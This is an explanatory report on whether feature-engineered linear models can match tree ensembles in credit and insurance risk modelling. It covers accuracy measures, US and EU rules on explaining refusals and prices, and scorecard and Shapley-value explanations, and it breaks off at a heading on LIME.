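# Linear models versus tree ensembles where decisions must be explained: the accuracy gap and whether feature engineering can close it

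## What are linear models and tree ensembles, and how is their accuracy compared?

Linear models and tree ensembles are two families of statistical models that estimate a risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default, from records of past cases. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-no questions about the inputs. Ensembles usually predict better, but lenders and insurers often still use linear models because they must explain refusals and prices to customers and supervisors, and a weighted sum is easy to explain. Logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is still the industry standard for estimating default risk, according to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), which uses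 the loan book of the Danish lender Nykredit.

A model's inputs are called features. Some features are raw variables, such as income, and analysts compute others from raw variables, such as debt divided by income. Trees find certain patterns in raw variables that a plain linear model misses. An analyst who knows these patterns can compute features that express them and give these to the linear model. Whether this lets the linear model match an ensemble's accuracy depends on the data and, to an awkward degree, on how one measures accuracy.

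### Linear models

Logistic regression works with the odds of default: the probability of default, p, divided by the probability of repayment, 1 − p. It sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features x:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

The weights b are the model's coefficients. Software chooses the values that make the defaults and repayments in the past data most probable. Suppose a lender's model has three coefficients: a constant of −4, a weight of 2.5 on credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) and a weight of 0.7 on the number of payments missed in the past year. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit and has missed two payments has log-odds of −4 + 2.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 2 = −0.6. The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

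An analyst can look at each part of that sum separately. The two missed payments contribute 1.4, as they would for any other applicant who had missed two. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about 2, but the resulting change in probability varies. The same applicant would have a 12% chance of default with no missed payments, 21% with one and 35% with two.

Insurers use generalised linear models (GLMs), a wider class that includes logistic regression. A GLM sets some function of the expected outcome equal to a weighted sum. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to price insurance. One GLM predicts how many claims a policyholder will file per year, a second predicts the average cost of a claim, and the technical price is the product of the two. At 0.1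 claims a year and 2,000 euros a claim, the price is 200 euros. Multiplying the predictions assumes that the number of claims and their cost are independent. If the function is a logarithm, coefficients become multipliers. For example, a coefficient of 0.3 for young drivers multiplies their expected number of claims by e^0.3, or about 1.35. If every feature is also a category, such as an age band, the whole model fits into a table of multipliers that an insurer can use as its tariff.

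### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree divides people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. To build one, the software searches the features and their possible cut-offs for the split that most reduces the prediction error. It repeats the search within each resulting group, and stops when the groups get too small or another split would reduce the error too little. A small tree for loans might first separate people who use more than 70% of their credit limit from everyone else, then split these heavy users by whether they have missed a payment. The applicant from the example above is in the group of heavy users with missed payments, so their predicted probability of default is that group's past default rate.

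Anyone can follow such a path, but single trees are not very accurate. Henckaerts and colleagues attribute this mainly to instability, meaning that slightly different data can produce a very different tree and therefore a rather different prediction for the same person.

A random forest removes much of a single tree's instability by averaging the predictions of many deep trees. Averaging helps more when the trees are less alike, so the software grows each tree on a random resample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. This keeps the trees from all starting with the same dominant variable.

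Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. The process begins with one constant prediction for everybody. The software then works out where the current predictions are too high or too low, fits a small tree to those errors, and adds a fraction of the correction to the running total:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + \lambda\, b(x)$$

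Here b(x) is the correction for x's group, and λ sets the step size. Henckaerts and colleagues used a λ of 0.01. In the simplest version, if the model currently predicts 0.10 claims a year for a group whose actual rate is 0.16, the next tree moves the prediction by a hundredth of the difference, to 0.1006. Small steps usually give better predictions but require more trees, often hundreds or thousands. XGBoost is the best-known program for gradient boosting.

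The finished sum is unreadable even though each tree in it can be read. In a boosted model of 500 trees, an applicant follows 500 paths, and the prediction is the total of 500 small numbers, none of which determines the result alone. Utilisation may appear in 300 of those paths, at dozens of different cut-offs, sometimes after a split on income and sometimes before a split on age. Rewriting the sum as one big tree does not help, because the number of groups multiplies. Two trees with four groups each can produce 16 combinations, three can produce 64, and ten can produce over a million.

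Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) formalised this in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. One problem they studied is checking whether a given set of an applicant's features settles the decision, whatever the values of the rest. A computer can check this quickly for a single tree or linear model. For a vote among many trees, the problem is coNP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty comes from combining the trees. It remains even when every tree has a small fixed size, but goes away when there are only a few trees. These are worst-case results, and a particular lender's ensemble may be easier to analyse.

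### Measuring accuracy

Lenders care a great deal about how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, because a borrower's rank determines their rating class and therefore their interest rate. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

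For example, a model scores five borrowers, two of whom later default and three of whom pay. It gives the defaulters probabilities of default of 0.40 and 0.15, and the payers 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Matching each defaulter with each payer makes six pairs. The first defaulter ranks above all three payers, and the second ranks above all but the one at 0.20. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

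Several other measures are in common use:

- The Gini index is the AUC on a different scale, 2 × AUC − 1, which makes it 0.67 for the five borrowers.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, over all possible cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of payers whose predicted risk lies above the cut-off.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better.
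- Deviance, the usual measure for insurance models, is larger the less probable the actual outcomes were under the model's predictions, so here too lower is better.

Like the AUC, the first two of these depend only on the order of the predictions. If the lender halved all five probabilities, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.23 to 0.30. An insurer uses its predictions to set prices, so a measure of order alone is not enough.

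These figures mean little unless they are calculated on people whose records were not used to build the model. A deep enough tree can put each past borrower in its own group and so "predict" the past perfectly. Analysts therefore hold back part of the data for testing, and the accuracy gap is the difference in performance between a tree ensemble and a linear model on the same held-back data.

The choice of which loans to hold back for testing matters because the lender will use the model on future applicants, and conditions change. A random fifth of a loan book comes from the same years as the rest. For loans from the US online lender Lending Club, *CredWise* (2026) reports default rates of 19.70% in 2007–2016, 23.12% in 2017 and 15.75% in 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not bind banks, lists "out-of-time" testing (on data from another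 period) alongside out-of-sample testing.

Some evidence also suggests that random splits favor tree ensembles. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared random and time-based splits of equal size on industrial data sets. On several of them, XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank when the test data came later than the training data, possibly because boosted trees exploit time-related patterns that a random split leaves in both the training and test data. The experiment didn't include a linear model, so it is only indirect evidence about the accuracy gap.

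In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of fuel use on a Canadian coast guard ship, tree ensembles did better than linear models under random splits but worse when the test set was the latest fifth of the records. The ship's data had one record per second, so a random split put near-duplicates of almost every test record into the training data. Loan data seldom contain such near-duplicates. In the Danish data of Brunholm and colleagues, XGBoost's lead over logistic regression in AUC shrank slightly, from 0.0038 on borrowers from the same period as the training data (2017–2019) to 0.0029 on borrowers from 2021–2024.

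### Threshold effects, interactions and the share of the gap closed

If an ensemble beats a linear model on the same features, the data must contain a pattern that the weighted sum does not express. One candidate is a threshold effect, where risk jumps when a variable crosses a certain value. In the loan model above, going from 85% to 95% utilisation adds 0.25 to the log-odds, the same as going from 10% to 20%. If real borrowers become much riskier above 90%, the model cannot represent that jump, but a tree can represent it with one split.

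Another candidate is an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. A missed payment may mean little for someone with plenty of unused credit and a great deal for someone at the limit, but the loan model adds 0.7 in both cases.

Feature engineering means computing new features from the raw variables before fitting the model. For the threshold, the analyst adds a feature that equals 1 when utilisation u is above 90% and 0 otherwise. For the interaction, the analyst multiplies that feature by the number of missed payments m:

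$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1u + b_2m + b_3\,\mathbb{1}(u>0.9) + b_4\,m\,\mathbb{1}(u>0.9)$$

This is still a linear model, since it adds up weighted features, and the ordinary fitting procedure works unchanged. To express how much such features achieve, one can compare their gain with the ensemble's:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{engineered linear model} - \text{plain linear model}}{\text{tree ensemble} - \text{plain linear model}}$$

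If the plain linear model has an AUC of 0.75, the ensemble 0.80 and the engineered model 0.78, the share of the gap closed is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. The Gini index always gives the same share as the AUC. The formula also works for the Brier score and deviance, where lower is better, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign.

The weakness of this number is that it depends on which plain linear model is the starting point. With the ensemble at 0.80 and the engineered model at 0.78, the share closed is 80% if a linear model on unprepared raw variables reaches only 0.70. But a competent analyst's ordinary linear model might already reach 0.77, and the same engineered model would then close only 33% of the gap. Published starting points do differ in this way. Henckaerts and colleagues start from a GLM whose continuous variables they had already cut into ranges, at points derived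 from flexible curves, which is itself a good deal of feature engineering. Brunholm and colleagues start from a plain logistic regression on three variables, which they selected from 50 averages and snapshots of month-end figures.

The size of the accuracy gap also depends on the choice of ensemble. On the loan-default data in *TabReD*, with a time-based split, the linear model had an AUC of 0.8168, the random forest 0.8269 and XGBoost 0.8670. An engineered linear model that matched the random forest would have closed a fifth of the gap to XGBoost.

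When the gap is tiny, the share of it closed can be almost meaningless, and the AUCs themselves are more informative. Brunholm and colleagues also built a linear model with richer features, which weights a borrower's daily account history over several months. On the test set its AUC was 0.8996, against 0.8902 for plain logistic regression and 0.8940 for XGBoost, so it closed 247% of the gap. Its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant, and XGBoost had received only the month-end features. When the researchers restricted the richer model to month-end figures too, its AUC fell to 0.8920, which closes about half of the gap and is no longer significantly better than plain logistic regression. On the later borrowers, the full version closed 269% of the gap by AUC but only 70% by the Brier score.

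## What do the rules require of a model?

The main US and EU rules for lenders and insurers allow tree ensembles as well as linear models. Whichever kind a firm uses, most of the rules require it to be able to give a refused applicant specific reasons, show a supervisor that the model is sound, or justify a price. Some of the rules are binding law and others are guidance, and nearly all the texts that come closest to discouraging complex models are guidance.

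### Reasons for refusal in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons. The statement is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action covers refusals and some changes to existing accounts, such as a lower credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, sets out the details in Regulation B, which is also binding.

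The regulation's notice section, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. An adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", so a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. Small businesses have nearly the same rights as consumers, but businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them.

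The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require lenders to disclose much detail. It sets no number of reasons, though the Bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lender whose model contains a jump in risk at 90% credit utilisation could therefore name utilisation without disclosing the 90% threshold.

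The commentary requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one that will baffle the applicant; the Bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. So a lender that uses a tree ensemble to refuse applicants, but takes the stated reasons from a separate, simpler model, risks naming factors that did not cause the refusal. The commentary describes two ways to pick the principal factors behind a score and accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

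Many lenders combine a score with other steps, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the step the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the score put the applicant in a grey zone and a loan officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If a fixed rule caused an automatic refusal, for example because of a past bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.

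A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These are factors in the score, which may be just one of many inputs to the lender's model, so the Bureau does not accept them as a substitute for the specific reasons ECOA requires.

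Regulation B has one rule about the inner workings of a model, and it concerns age. A lender may use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, but may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of applicants who are 62 or older. Roughly, their age must count at least as favourably as that of any younger group. An examiner can check this on a scorecard by comparing the points for each age range. A tree ensemble that meets the rule is also lawful, but it has no such table, so the lender would have to constrain the model, test it at length, or leave age out.

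### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

For three years the CFPB also had an explicit position on complex models. In a May 2022 circular, it wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's note on the ruling, pointed out that lenders had to meet the notice duty even when another company supplied the model.

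A footnote to the circular covers post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method after training to explain a model's output. The Bureau noted that these explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. This is about as close as a US federal agency has come to warning lenders against tree ensembles, but it does not rule them out for lenders that can do the validation.

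In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau said that lenders could not choose the closest reason on its sample forms' checklist if that did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. This matters for models with many unusual inputs, including linear ones, because an engineered feature may not match any reason on a standard list.

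In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with more than 60 other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation of the law but did not change the law, and nothing in ECOA or Regulation B exempts complicated models. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued to members of Congress in August that ECOA already requires specific, accurate reasons and that regulators should reject the claim that complexity excuses a lender. This seems right on the legal text. The withdrawal made enforcement by the CFPB less likely under its current leadership, but refused applicants can still sue.

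### What changed in April 2026

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but not its requirements for refusal notices. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective from July 21, covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, lists the notice section among the parts that "remain untouched". The sample refusal notices were still in the federal code in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

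A second rule, dated May 1, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. This reporting requirement can be confused with the applicant's own right to reasons, which is in a different part of the regulation.

The change on disparate impact could also affect the choice of model, though less directly. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, such as a scoring formula. Under the old commentary, such a practice could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. A lender could cite an ensemble's extra accuracy as its business need, and a claimant could respond with another model, perhaps a linear one, that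 predicted nearly as well and refused fewer people from the group.

Under the new text, ECOA forbids neutral criteria only where they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them to do so. But lenders still can't safely stop testing for disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points to New York and Illinois laws that allow disparate-impact claims, and to private ECOA lawsuits, which remain possible and in which courts need not defer to the CFPB's interpretation. For mortgages, the federal Fair Housing Act also still supports disparate-impact claims. According to NCLC, a housing group has sued to overturn the new rule.

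States have also acted on lenders' models. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included a failure to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. In 2024 Colorado passed a general law on AI in important decisions, including lending and insurance. The law originally required firms to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much the AI system contributed to it, and to let them correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature has since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. Neither the law's original requirements nor the Massachusetts case depended on whether a model was linear.

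### How US supervisors look at bank models

Bank supervisors are concerned that a bad model will lose the bank money, which is a different concern from that of consumer law. Their main text is SR 26-2, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued on April 17, 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks handled models since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers tree ensembles and AI models other than generative and agentic AI.

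The agencies say that inherent risk "increases with model complexity" and with the number or importance of the model's assumptions. SR 11-7 contained much the same idea. The agencies also consider materiality, meaning how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. A logistic regression used to decide every mortgage application could therefore deserve more scrutiny than a boosted model used to pick recipients for a mailing. A bank should check a more complex model more thoroughly, which raises the cost of using an ensemble but doesn't rule it out.

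SR 26-2 is also flexible about how a model is validated. Validation normally includes a review of the model's theory and design, which suits a linear model because reviewers can inspect each coefficient. The agencies write that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore defend an ensemble to supervisors partly by comparing its accuracy with that of a logistic regression on the same data.

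The guidance is not enforceable as such. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices stemming from poor management of model risk. Banks may still treat the guidance as more than advice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the old SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act governs which rules agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding did not turn SR 11-7 into enforceable law, but it fits the experience of bankers who felt they had little choice about following it.

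The OCC, which supervises national banks, published its own version, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the same bulletin, it rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI. A month later, the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

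In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for AI in general. The framework has little to do with tree ensembles, because the OCC (2026) leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic to the April guidance in its first footnote. Where the framework does apply, examiners may classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Explainability is one of nine listed factors, along with others such as reversibility and data sensitivity, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal obligations.

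Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. For ordinary scoring models, the first demand largely repeats what ECOA requires, as the group's own August submission implies. The case for audits is stronger because a refused applicant can see whether a notice is specific but not whether it is accurate, and SR 26-2 sets no test of accuracy for explanations.

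### Credit scoring in the European Union

In Europe the right to an explanation comes mostly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

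In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, and the court rejected credit bureaus' argument that they only calculate scores and the lender decides. The ruling applies equally to scores from a logistic regression and from an ensemble, because it depends on the score's role in the decision.

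In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

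A lender can't satisfy the ruling by publishing the coefficients of a logistic regression, so using a readable formula doesn't guarantee compliance. A lender can give an explanation such as "with 5,000 euros more income you would have passed" for any model it can rerun with changed inputs, including a tree ensemble. Under the ruling, companies also can't refuse to explain a decision by claiming trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

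The revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, creates a more specific right for consumer loans. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The directive does not prescribe the type of model either.

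The EU's AI Act will add requirements for the systems themselves. It classes AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks, allow for human oversight and make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". People affected by a decision can ask the firm to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and insurance.

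High-risk status brings paperwork and controls but does not ban ensembles. The type of model could still affect whether a system counts as AI under the Act at all. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission wrote that some systems based on established methods such as linear or logistic regression fall outside the Act's definition because they don't go beyond basic data processing. A lender might therefore argue that the Act does not apply to its plain logistic scorecard. That argument is far from settled, because the guidelines are not binding, the passage concerns systems for mathematical optimisation, and the Act expressly lists credit scoring, where logistic regression is the standard method, as a high-risk use. If the argument succeeded, it would give linear models their clearest legal advantage under these rules.

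Banks face further requirements if they use their own default estimates to calculate their required capital. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding, these estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". A bank's documentation must also let an outsider understand how the bank graded each borrower and replicate the grade. The regulation requires good predictive power as well, so a bank can't accept just any loss of accuracy in exchange for a simpler model.

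The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, addressed the use of machine learning in these capital models in a 2021 discussion paper and a 2023 follow-up report. It advised banks to avoid overly complex models where simpler ones give similar results, and to make sure that staff and management understand the model. In its 2025 guide to internal models, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, similarly said that a machine learning model's performance has to justify its complexity. These texts come closest to a preference for linear models, but that preference depends on the size of the accuracy gap. XGBoost's large lead on the loan data in *TabReD* would be a much stronger argument for an ensemble than its tiny lead in the Danish data of Brunholm and colleagues.

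### Insurance prices

US insurers answer mainly to state regulators. State laws generally require that rates not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", where unfair discrimination means charging different prices to people whose expected costs are alike. In many lines of insurance, the company must file its rates and the method used to set them with the state regulator, and in some states it must wait for approval. A GLM whose inputs are all categories suits this process because the insurer can file its table of multipliers and the regulator can recalculate any customer's price by hand. The equivalent filing for a boosted model would have to contain every tree.

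In 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a paper on reviewing predictive models. It listed questions for GLMs, and the NAIC later added questions for tree-based models. For a GLM, reviewers look at individual coefficients and whether each is statistically distinguishable from zero. Trees have no coefficients, so reviewers ask about settings such as the number and depth of the trees, and request plots showing how important each variable is and how the prediction changes with it. For both kinds of model, they look for a plausible connection between a variable and the cost of claims. The paper is guidance, and each state decides what to require.

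California comes closer than most states to regulating the structure of the model. For car insurance, the law requires that a customer's driving record affect the price most, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. Other permitted factors must carry less weight than these three. To show that it complies, an insurer must be able to measure each factor's weight. Measuring this is standard with a GLM, but in a tree ensemble a factor's influence varies from customer to customer and depends on how it is measured.

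The FCRA, a federal law, also requires insurers to notify anyone they refuse or charge more because of information in a credit report. Insurance has no equivalent of ECOA's general right to specific reasons, so customers whose premiums rise for other reasons depend on state law for an explanation.

In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties cover life and health insurance but not car and home insurance. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed the remaining uses in an August 2025 opinion, which guides national supervisors on applying existing insurance law to AI and creates no new requirements. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, with more technical detail for supervisors and plain language for customers. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and where an insurer can't fully explain a system, other safeguards such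 as closer human oversight can partly compensate. An insurer could therefore use an opaque model for a low-stakes purpose and still meet EIOPA's expectations.

### What firms must judge for themselves

Supervisors ask that a model's performance justify its complexity, but none of the texts specifies how much accuracy an ensemble must add, or on which measure, so firms must decide for themselves. A gain of 0.01 in AUC might be worth millions to a large card issuer and almost nothing to a small bank with 2,000 loans. Firms must also decide how closely an explanation has to match the model's behavior for its reasons to count as accurate. US lenders can choose how to select the reasons, and two acceptable methods can produce different lists for the same applicant.

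The drawback of this freedom is uncertainty. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that uncertainty about regulators' expectations, compliance and technical implementation has affected lenders' adoption of machine learning, especially at small and mid-sized banks with fewer resources. Many of these banks are below the $30 billion mark, where the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter least. Relief from the guidance may therefore help them little, because the notice duty applies to lenders of every size and they have fewer specialists to work out how to meet it with an ensemble.

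Under ECOA, a lender that gives applicants inaccurate reasons is liable for their actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case or, in a class action, up to $500,000 or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. A lender that keeps a sound but somewhat less accurate logistic regression loses money through extra defaults and lost customers, but regulators will rarely object. A cautious compliance department can therefore prefer the linear model even though no rule requires it.

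## How is a refusal explained from each kind of model?

A lender can meet the duty to give specific, accurate reasons more easily with a linear model than with a tree ensemble. To explain a refusal, the lender compares the applicant with a reference, such as an average applicant, and finds the variables that account for the difference in score. With a linear model, this takes one subtraction per variable, and the lender's only real choice is the reference. With a tree ensemble, the lender must also decide how to divide the effect of a combination of variables among them, and show that its software did this correctly.

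### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard is a linear model written as a table that assigns points to each range of each variable. Suppose more points mean less risk, the lender requires 150 points, and an applicant scores 110.

| Variable (applicant's value) | Points scored | Best possible | Lost against best | Average applicant | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (80%) | 20 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 25 |
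| Missed payments in the past year (1) | 35 | 60 | 25 | 55 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account (4 years) | 25 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Credit applications in the past six months (2) | 30 | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 240 | 130 | 170 | 60 |

The reasons given for a refusal can depend on the baseline used to measure lost points, even when the applicant's record and the scorecard stay the same. If the notice lists the two characteristics on which this applicant lost the most points relative to the maximum, the reasons are the age of the oldest account and credit utilisation. If the baseline is the average applicant's points instead, the reasons are credit utilisation and missed payments.

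The best possible score is a poor reference when few people reach the top range of a variable. The average applicant here gets only 35 of the 75 points for account age, so most people lose many points on it, and the lender would cite it in many refusals. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe values at or near the maximum as a common choice, but suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. The two example methods in the Regulation B commentary use averages, one of all applicants and the other of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

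Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the passing score. A refusal notice should explain why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and show the applicant where they fell short. This seems right, but the commentary doesn't require it.

Once the lender has fixed the reference, nothing else is open to argument. If D marks the declined applicant's values and A those of the reference, variable k contributes

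$$E_k = b_k\,(x_k^D - x_k^A)$$

to the difference in score. No other variable appears in the formula, so an examiner can check the reasons with the points table and a pencil. The lender can also work out what would have changed the decision, which is the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice has suggested. If utilisation below 30% earns the full 60 points, the applicant would have gained 40 points and passed.

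### Shapley values

A tree ensemble has no points table, because the effect of a variable can depend on all the others. The usual solution comes from a 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a refusal, the method starts with the reference's values and switches them to the applicant's one variable at a time, noting how much each switch changes the predicted risk. Since the changes can depend on the order of the switches, it averages over all possible orders. With n variables in a set N, variable k gets

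$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here v(S) is the model's log-odds of default for a hybrid applicant with the declined applicant's values for the variables in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before k.

Suppose a boosted model scores the applicant from the table above. To keep the sum short, the reference differs only in utilisation (40%) and missed payments (none). The model gives these log-odds of default:

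| | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 40% | −3.0 (reference) | −2.2 |
| Utilisation 80% | −2.4 | −0.6 (applicant) |

The reference has a 5% chance of default and the applicant 35%, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds. Switching utilisation first adds 0.6, and the missed payment then adds 1.8. In the other order, the missed payment adds 0.8 and utilisation then adds 1.6. The average for utilisation is (0.6 + 1.6)/2 = 1.1, and for the missed payment (1.8 + 0.8)/2 = 1.3. The two shares add up to 2.4, and the missed payment is the leading reason because its share is larger.

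In a linear model, each switch has the same effect in every order, so the Shapley values are the points lost. In the ensemble, the two variables have a joint effect of 1.0 that appears only when both are adverse, and the Shapley method gives half of it to each. This equal split is a convention that treats the variables symmetrically, but nothing in the data or in lending law establishes that it is the correct division.

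Nair and colleagues, then at Wells Fargo, adapted Baseline Shapley, the version with a single reference, to explain refusals. They tried it on simulated records of 50,000 card customers with ten variables. One applicant had a predicted default risk of 29.4%, above the 25% limit, and the reference had 1.6%. Credit age accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and credit inquiries over the past 12 months accounted for 31.2%. Card inquiries over 24 months accounted for only 5.7%, although the applicant was further from the reference on that count. The two inquiry counts were highly correlated, so the researchers treated them as one variable, which accounted for 36.2%.

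Four variables require 16 hybrids, but 20 require over a million, and credit models can have hundreds of variables. TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, avoids enumerating the hybrids. A boosted model's log-odds are the sum of its trees' outputs, and Shapley values add in the same way, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately and add the results. Within a tree, it tracks all the orders together as it moves down the branches. This gives the exact average over every order, and the computing time depends on the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with each extra variable.

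The arithmetic is exact, but the lender still has to define what the model should predict when a variable is absent. One version of TreeSHAP fills in values from reference applicants, as in the calculation above. Another follows both branches at a split on the absent variable and weights them by the share of training borrowers who took each. If 30% of borrowers had utilisation above 70%, the high-utilisation branch gets a weight of 0.3. The two versions can give different answers for the same applicant. For refusal notices, the version with reference applicants is the more natural choice because it resembles the comparisons in the commentary.

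### LIME and its instability

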